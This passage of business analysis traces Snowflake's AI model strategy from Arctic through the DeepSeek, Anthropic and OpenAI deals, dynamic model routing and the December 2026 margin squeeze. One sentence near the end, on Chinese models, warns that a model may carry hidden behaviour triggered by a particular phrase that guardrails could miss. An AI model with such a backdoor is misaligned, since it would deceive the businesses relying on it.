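Data could stay within the perimeter and still move to another cloud or country. Snowflake said that customers on any cloud and in any region could use OpenAI's models, which at first ran only in the United States. A German company with its data on Amazon's cloud would therefore have had to send its text to a Microsoft data center in America. A company with strict rules about where its data may go would have had to check whether they allowed this.

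The perimeter also doesn't protect a company from someone who logs in with an employee's password. In 2024 intruders got into the data of 165 Snowflake customers through the customers' own accounts. Ramaswamy told Masters of Scale in April 2025 that outside investigators had found no breach of Snowflake's own systems and that security was a shared responsibility. Snowflake has since started watching for stolen passwords and shutting off accounts that use them. This matters more as chatbots get better at finding information, because intruders can use them too.

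### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 did about as well in math, coding and reasoning as o1, OpenAI's leading model of this kind. DeepSeek had also reported unusually low training costs. Many American companies were nervous about using R1.

Snowflake offered R1 in a private preview, and customers had to ask their sales representative for access. Snowflake ran the model in the United States and said that it shared no data with DeepSeek. Ramaswamy told Masters of Scale that his engineers "had it out in two days flat", and that they worked that fast partly to check that they still could.

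Ramaswamy distinguished DeepSeek's R1 model from its app. The app sends whatever people type to servers in China, which he agreed was a bad idea for business data. A copy of the weights on Snowflake's machines sends nothing to DeepSeek, so he concluded that hosting it did not introduce "any kind of security compromise". He was right about where the data goes, although a model can also cause trouble through what it writes, such as faulty code. Snowflake let customers turn on Cortex Guard for R1, but that filter looks for content such as violence and hate and would not catch a bug.

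The interviewer asked Ramaswamy whether such a cheap model made him anxious. He said this was the part he liked. If capable models are free, he said, "the value of the data that is in Snowflake goes up", while the model companies lose value and have to work harder. He also liked running models "without paying a toll" to other companies.

This is probably his most candid explanation of why Snowflake wants open models. It follows from how Snowflake charges for computing. It holds even if Snowflake makes no models of its own, as long as others keep releasing good ones, as Meta and DeepSeek were doing in early 2025.

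### "We changed our minds again"

By spring 2025 Ramaswamy was less sure that open models would be enough. He told The Data Cloud Podcast that the year before he had expected open source models to match the strongest ones. He added, "Now we are not quite sure, and then we changed our minds again." He gave this as an example of how hard it is to make long-term predictions in AI. He did not say what had changed his mind either time, though DeepSeek may have prompted the second change.

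Later in the same interview he said that "the best models on the planet" came from "the likes of Anthropic and OpenAI". That view explains why Snowflake had signed those two deals, though it leaves open whether others might catch up.

He had also become blunter about Snowflake's own ambitions. In June 2024 he described its researchers as "very competent at foundation models". In April 2025 he told Masters of Scale that most companies "have no business of pretending that they are foundation model companies", because the work takes rare skills and "a very, very big wallet". He did not mention that Snowflake had released its own foundation model a year earlier.

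He also oversimplified Snowflake's past a little when he said that the company had not chased the hype by offering to "fine-tune and host models for you" as a new line of business. In July 2024, Snowflake had advertised both services for Llama 3.1. He may have meant that it offered them to support its data business rather than as a separate business, in which case his statement would be fair.

### Openness and profit

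In the same spring podcast, the host asked Ramaswamy how openness was spreading from data to AI models. He called it "a subtle and really important question" and pointed out that Snowflake is a company and "not a nonprofit". He said it was "an interesting challenge" to embrace openness and still meet the company's duty to shareholders, and that Snowflake's solution was to focus on what customers wanted.

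He then gave two examples, neither of which was an open model. The first was Iceberg, the open data format, which Snowflake adopted because customers, many of whom had just been through long and risky moves away from older databases, did not want their data trapped in another system. The second was that customers could connect Snowflake's search and data tools to other companies' software, including Microsoft's. Connecting to these tools is useful, but it doesn't let anyone see or change how they work.

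Ramaswamy seems to use "open" mainly to mean that customers can move their data and combine products from different companies. This is quite different from the freedoms in the Open Source Initiative's definition. Adding Claude makes Snowflake more open in his sense because customers have one more option, but it makes no difference under the Initiative's definition. He had never presented Snowflake as an open source company, and told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that it was "closed-source software for the most part".

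The evidence for a retreat is mixed. Snowflake backed away from the idea that it should make general-purpose models and give them away. In April 2024 it called Arctic the most open model of its kind, and a year later its chief executive thought that few companies should try to make one. But it kept offering open-weight models to customers and publishing software that made them cheaper to run. It had also sold proprietary models from the start. Ramaswamy announced Mistral Large in his first week as chief executive, seven weeks before Arctic.

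Snowflake is open where openness makes other companies' products cheaper or easier to replace, and it keeps most of its own core software closed. This explanation is simpler than "following the customers" and covers more of the facts. Customer demand explains much of what Snowflake did, including the Anthropic and OpenAI deals, but not everything. Snowflake hosted DeepSeek within two days, hardly long enough to find out how many customers wanted it, and Ramaswamy's stated reasons were speed, cost and independence from suppliers.

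### What became of Arctic

Snowflake added Arctic to Cortex AI alongside Llama 3 and Reka Core when it made the service's text functions generally available in 2024. In February 2025 it was still advertising Arctic's "open source language and embedding models". In 2025 Snowflake also scheduled a round of withdrawals that included Llama 2, the first model it had announced for Cortex, and both of Reka's models, but not Arctic.

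Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* set April 28, 2026 as the date for withdrawing Arctic, two years and four days after its launch. After that date, queries from customers who had not switched to another model would fail. The same notice covered Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both about a year younger than Arctic, so Snowflake was retiring other companies' older models as well as its own.

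Other open-weight models soon followed. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for June 2026* gave July 10 as the last day for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 405B, both of which Snowflake had been quick to host. It also listed two Snowflake-llama models, with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their names suggest that Snowflake had adapted them from Meta's Llama models, and that at least some of its work on general-purpose models after Arctic went into improving another company's models.

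The Arctic name has lived on in smaller and more specialized tools:

- **Arctic Embed** is a family of open source embedding models. They turn a piece of text into a list of numbers, so that a search engine can find passages with a similar meaning even if they use different words. Snowflake added support for them to Cortex in 2024.
- **Arctic-TILT** extracts information such as names and amounts from documents. It ran inside a product called Document AI, which Snowflake later replaced with a simpler function, as Snowflake's *Document AI decommission* explains.
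- **Arctic Inference** is software for running models more efficiently. Snowflake released it in May 2025 along with an open source model that turns questions into SQL, according to Kerner (2025), in *How Snowflakes open-source text-to-SQL and Arctic inference models*.

All of these do jobs that Snowflake's customers need done many times a day, and a small model can often do them well at a low price. This work is much closer to what Ramaswamy's team did at Neeva, which used small models to summarize web pages, than to Arctic.

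Snowflake could withdraw Arctic only from its own service, and anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using the model under Apache 2.0. Customers who relied on Claude Sonnet 3.7 had no such option, since Anthropic had never released that model's weights.

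## Open models as the cheaper option, December 2025 to December 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Snowflake signed $200 million deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell proprietary models. By August it was preparing to move customers' simpler work to cheaper open-weight models, including two from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. Ramaswamy said both steps gave customers a choice. In December 2026 he told investors that open models could also help restore Snowflake's profit margins, which AI had pushed down.

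### Deals with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Snowflake (2025) announced a "multi-year, $200 million agreement" with Anthropic on December 3, 2025. Snowflake would offer Claude to its 12,600 customers on all three major clouds, whereas the 2024 deal had started in some of Amazon's US data centers. The two companies would also sell together to large businesses. Claude would be a key model in Snowflake Intelligence, an agent that answers employees' questions about company data. (An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps.)

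Snowflake did not say in the announcement who would pay the $200 million, or over how many years. Snowflake most likely committed to buying $200 million worth of Claude usage, since it resells the model to its customers, but the sum could also cover other things. Ramaswamy said only that the companies had "nine-figure alignment". The same day, according to Channel Dive, he said "customer choice and flexibility" were at the core of Snowflake's approach to AI.

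Snowflake expanded its partnership with Google in January 2026, adding Gemini 3 to Cortex AI, according to TechTarget's *Snowflake boosts Google partnership, integrates Gemini 3*. The companies also agreed to sell together and to let customers buy through Google's online marketplace, according to techpartner.news' *Google Cloud and Snowflake expand collaboration*. When Snowflake later summed up the year's partnerships, it gave a price for the Anthropic deal but not for Google's.

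The OpenAI deal followed on February 2. Snowflake (2026) again gave the value as $200 million over several years, without saying who would pay. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.2, became available on all three clouds and in Snowflake Intelligence. OpenAI already used Snowflake to track its experiments and analyze data, and Snowflake already gave its employees ChatGPT Enterprise.

On June 1, 2026, Snowflake (2026) and Anthropic announced "significant momentum" in their partnership but gave no new sum or contract length. Most concretely, businesses could put some of the money they had already committed to spending with Anthropic toward Snowflake's AI products. Claude also powered Cortex Code (CoCo), a coding agent that Snowflake called the fastest-growing product in its history.

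### Partners and competitors

That same day, Ramaswamy told reporters at Snowflake's annual conference that every software company, including Snowflake, had to be on guard as Anthropic and OpenAI each grew into trillion-dollar companies. Chi-gyu Hwang reported the briefing in the Korean publication DigitalToday. Ramaswamy also discussed the subject on a podcast from Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund. In the episode notes, *HIGHLIGHTS*, the hosts summarized his view that model companies were now a bigger threat than anyone else in tech.

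A sales manager who wants last month's figures can ask Snowflake's agent, or ask Claude or ChatGPT, which can fetch the numbers from Snowflake. Snowflake earns something from the query either way. The threat is that in the second case the manager gets used to the model company's product, and Snowflake learns less about what its users want. Christian Kleinerman, Snowflake's head of product, told the same reporters that leaving this part of the business to outsiders would be a major strategic risk. The analysts Dave Vellante and George Gilbert agreed, in SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake, Databricks and the model makers* (2026), that Snowflake was now competing with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

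Hwang reported that Ramaswamy was confident because Snowflake did not rely on revenue from closed models, which he thought put it in a good position to cut customers' costs quickly. This is a little hard to reconcile with Snowflake's other announcement that day, which credited Claude with powering its fastest-growing product. Snowflake could switch to other models, but it had not shown that CoCo would work or sell as well without Claude.

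### The prediction that Big Tech's grip would loosen

Ramaswamy's first prediction for 2026, published in Fortune on December 28, 2025, was that "Big Tech's Grip on AI Models Will Loosen". He thought DeepSeek's training methods had disproved most people's assumption that only a handful of giants could afford to build competitive models. Companies were also customizing open source models with their own data, which was faster and cheaper than starting from nothing. He concluded that "far more organizations" would make tailored models instead of relying only on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

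This was more hopeful than his view in April 2025, when he said that most companies had no business pretending to be makers of foundation models. The two views are compatible because customizing a model costs far less than training one. Customization also suits Snowflake, which holds the data that companies would use for it.

By late 2026, part of Ramaswamy's prediction had come true. Strong open-weight models were available from several companies outside the American giants, and businesses were using them. Semafor's *Momentum builds for Chinese models* (2026) reported in August that Harvey, a startup that sells AI to lawyers, had built an in-house model partly from Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This is what he had predicted, but Harvey is an AI company, so its example is weak evidence that ordinary banks or retailers were doing the same. The models Snowflake itself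 added that month were for customers to use without customizing them first.

The big model companies hadn't lost much of their power either. Ramaswamy warned about their size in June, and in December he was still talking about negotiating better prices with them. He also predicted in the Fortune article that employees who chose tools such as ChatGPT and Claude for themselves would remain the main force behind companies' use of AI, which would strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic.

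### "Intelligence efficiency"

At the June briefing, Ramaswamy said a cheaper model would do for tasks such as sorting customer feedback into ten categories, which didn't need a large model, but that coding and complex planning still benefited from the best ones. For some work, Snowflake's CoCo could avoid using a model at all by turning a simple, repeated skill into ordinary program code, which gives the same result every time and uses no tokens.

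He developed the argument in Snowflake's *Intelligence Efficiency*, an essay published under his name on August 18, 2026. He defined intelligence efficiency as how well a company turns "compute, models, data and context into business impact". Customers were spending heavily on AI and had begun to ask what they were getting for it. He wrote that for many jobs, especially simple and well-defined ones, the leading open models performed strongly "at a fraction of the cost of frontier models".

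His main point was that when a task gets cheaper, companies can afford to automate more work, including work that was previously not worth the money. He hoped that more choice would also increase competition and speed up innovation. Since the best model for a task might be a different one in six months, he advised companies to keep a range of models rather than standardize on one.

Snowflake had promoted Arctic in 2024 by stressing its Apache 2.0 license and published training recipes. Ramaswamy's essay does not discuss the new open models' licenses or training data. He had come to value open models mainly for their price and the competition they create.

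### How model routing works

Customers with a dozen models to choose from need some way of choosing. Snowflake's answer was dynamic model routing, announced the same day as the essay. It is part of Cortex AI Gateway, a control point for AI agents that Snowflake had introduced in July, according to Techzine's *Snowflake lets Cortex AI gateway choose models itself*. It works in CoCo, in CoWork (Snowflake's assistant for business users) and in other companies' agents that connect through the gateway. From Ramaswamy's essay and Snowflake's *Better AI Economics for Every Task* (2026), the product announcement, the process is as follows:

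1. The customer's administrator approves a list of models and decides how to trade off quality, cost and speed. The gateway also follows the customer's existing rules about where data may go.
2. At each step of an agent's work, the gateway picks the cheapest approved model that it expects to do that step well.
3. The model does the work, and the gateway records which model handled the request.
4. A second model grades the result. The gateway uses the grades to make better choices later.

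Suppose a manager asks an agent why sales fell in March. The agent might use a cheap model to sort customer complaints by subject and a frontier model to work out the cause, but the manager sees only the answer.

Ramaswamy wrote that customers could "now" set these rules, but the feature was not yet available. Constellation Research's *Snowflake to add dynamic model routing to Cortex AI Gateway* reported that it would enter private preview, a trial for selected customers, "shortly". DeepSeek-V4-Flash was already in private preview, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was due to follow.

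### Snowflake's tests

Snowflake tested the routing with agents that built a data pipeline in dbt, a common tool for preparing data for analysis. Snowflake said that routing was up to three times as token-efficient as using only a frontier model, with comparable quality. In a second test, engineering teams completed as many code changes as before with about 25% fewer tokens.

Both tests were internal, and Snowflake offered the details only on request. "Up to three times" is a best case. More importantly, Snowflake counted tokens, not dollars. A token from an open model usually costs much less than one from a frontier model, so the savings in money could be larger than the savings in tokens. Snowflake did not specify whether its count includes the tokens used for grading. If it doesn't, the savings could be smaller.

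Snowflake also tested individual models on ADE-bench, a set of realistic data tasks created by the company behind dbt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 74.4%, failing about a quarter of the tasks but still beating the leading proprietary model in the test, which Snowflake did not name. Snowflake took this as a sign that open models had "caught up where it matters most for data teams". One benchmark is limited evidence for such a broad claim, but if the result holds up, it weakens Ramaswamy's advice from June to use top models for coding.

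The result for Z.ai is less useful because Snowflake tested GLM-5.2 but was adding GLM-5.3, which may well do better. Snowflake's product announcement put GLM-5.2's score at 66%, while Verdict reported 62.8% in its coverage of the launch. Snowflake said that GLM-5.2 used fewer tokens than any other model in the test.

### What a cheaper model might save

An invented example shows how grading and mistakes can reduce the savings. A retailer wants to sort 100,000 customer comments into ten categories.

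- A frontier model costs 4 cents per comment and gets 2% of them wrong.
- An open-weight model costs 0.4 cents per comment and gets 8% wrong.
- A grading model costs 1 cent for each answer it checks. It catches three-quarters of the open model's mistakes and raises no false alarms. The frontier model then redoes those comments correctly.
- An employee finds and fixes all the remaining mistakes, at a cost of $1 each.

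| Invented costs | Frontier model only | Open-weight model with grading |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | $4,000 | $400 |
| Grading | $0 | $1,000 |
| Second attempt | $0 | $240 |
| Fixing the remaining 2,000 mistakes | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$6,000** | **$3,640** |

The open model is 90% cheaper per comment, but the whole job is only 39% cheaper. If the grader caught half of the mistakes instead of three-quarters, the total cost would rise to $5,560, erasing most of the savings. With no second attempt, the employee would have to fix 8,000 comments and the total would be $9,400, far more than with the frontier model alone.

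Snowflake described the grades as a way to improve later choices, and did not mention redoing work that gets a poor grade. A customer would need to know whether the gateway makes a second attempt, and how often the grader is wrong, before expecting to save money on work where mistakes are expensive.

### Chinese models on Snowflake's servers

Snowflake had hosted DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, when many American companies were nervous about Chinese models. Ramaswamy discussed Chinese models again on the Big Technology Podcast in February 2026. According to the show's notes, the episode explains why they "might actually be a net positive for the US", though this is the show's wording and not necessarily his. That view would be consistent with how he welcomed DeepSeek's free model in 2025, since American businesses would benefit from training that Chinese companies had paid for.

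By August the nervousness was fading, Semafor reported, but companies still worried mainly that a Chinese model might expose their data and that its answers might reflect Chinese government censorship. Mayank Upadhyay, Snowflake's head of security and trust, replied that Snowflake hosted the models itself and had put guardrails on them. He added that he used them for fairly objective data processing and was "not going to these models to ask them cultural questions".

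Hosting deals well with the first worry, as it did for R1, because DeepSeek and Z.ai receive none of the data. They also can't change or switch off Snowflake's copy. In this respect, an open Chinese model can be easier to control than a proprietary American one. Anthropic said Snowflake's customers would get Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's AI services, so their requests to Claude depend on at least one other company.

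But hosting a model in an American data center doesn't change what it learned in training. It will still avoid any subjects its developer trained it to avoid. Any tendency to write insecure code will also remain, as will any hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular phrase, and guardrails may miss both. With any model, a customer would be wise to limit the damage by restricting what an agent may do and checking its work.

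Upadhyay's answer on censorship is convincing for jobs such as matching invoices, but less so for CoWork, where business users can ask anything. An analyst might want a summary of the political risks to a supplier in Taiwan, and with automatic routing the analyst doesn't choose the model that writes it. An administrator can keep Chinese models off the approved list, but then the company also loses the savings on simpler work. A rule that allows Chinese models only for some subjects would be more useful.

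Anyone can also download the same weights and run them without Snowflake's guardrails, for instance to write scams. In his Fortune article and his August essay, Ramaswamy wrote about open models as a way for businesses to save money. He did not discuss this kind of misuse in either piece, or whether governments should regulate open weights.

### The December 2026 earnings call

On December 2, 2026, Snowflake reported quarterly product revenue of $1.68 billion, up 45% from a year earlier. Ramaswamy told analysts that customers were moving more data into Snowflake because they could get value from it, which increased their use of its AI products (Wheatley, 2026, *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss*). CoCo had more than 12,100 accounts and CoWork had 8,500.

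But this growth was less profitable. Snowflake's adjusted product gross margin, the share of product revenue left after the cost of providing the service, fell from 76% to 72.6% in a year, according to 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the call. On that quarter's revenue, that is a difference of about $57 million. EconoTimes' *Snowflake Raises Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion* (2026) reported that Snowflake also cut its full-year margin forecast to 73.5%. The new finance chief, Brad Floering, attributed this mainly to AI work, which earns a lower margin than Snowflake's traditional business and had grown faster than expected.

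Management said that for now it cared more about getting customers to use CoCo and CoWork than about the margin. 金融界 reported that Ramaswamy listed several ways to improve the margin over time. Snowflake could negotiate better prices with model makers and cloud companies, use AI to make its own systems more efficient, and host open models on its own GPUs. Hosting open models would also help Snowflake negotiate, because a company that can move work to DeepSeek has more bargaining power with Anthropic.

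In June and August, Ramaswamy had argued that open models would lower customers' costs. In December he was also counting on them to raise Snowflake's margin. Both can happen only if Snowflake and its customers share the savings. If a task costs Snowflake ten cents less on an open model, the customer saves only the part of the ten cents that Snowflake passes on.

Snowflake also runs the system that chooses the model. Ramaswamy calls the company a "neutral" platform, but it may earn more from some models than others, which would give it a reason to favor those models. Customers can decide which models to allow and look up which one handled each request. They would have to run their own comparison to find out whether another model would have been better value.
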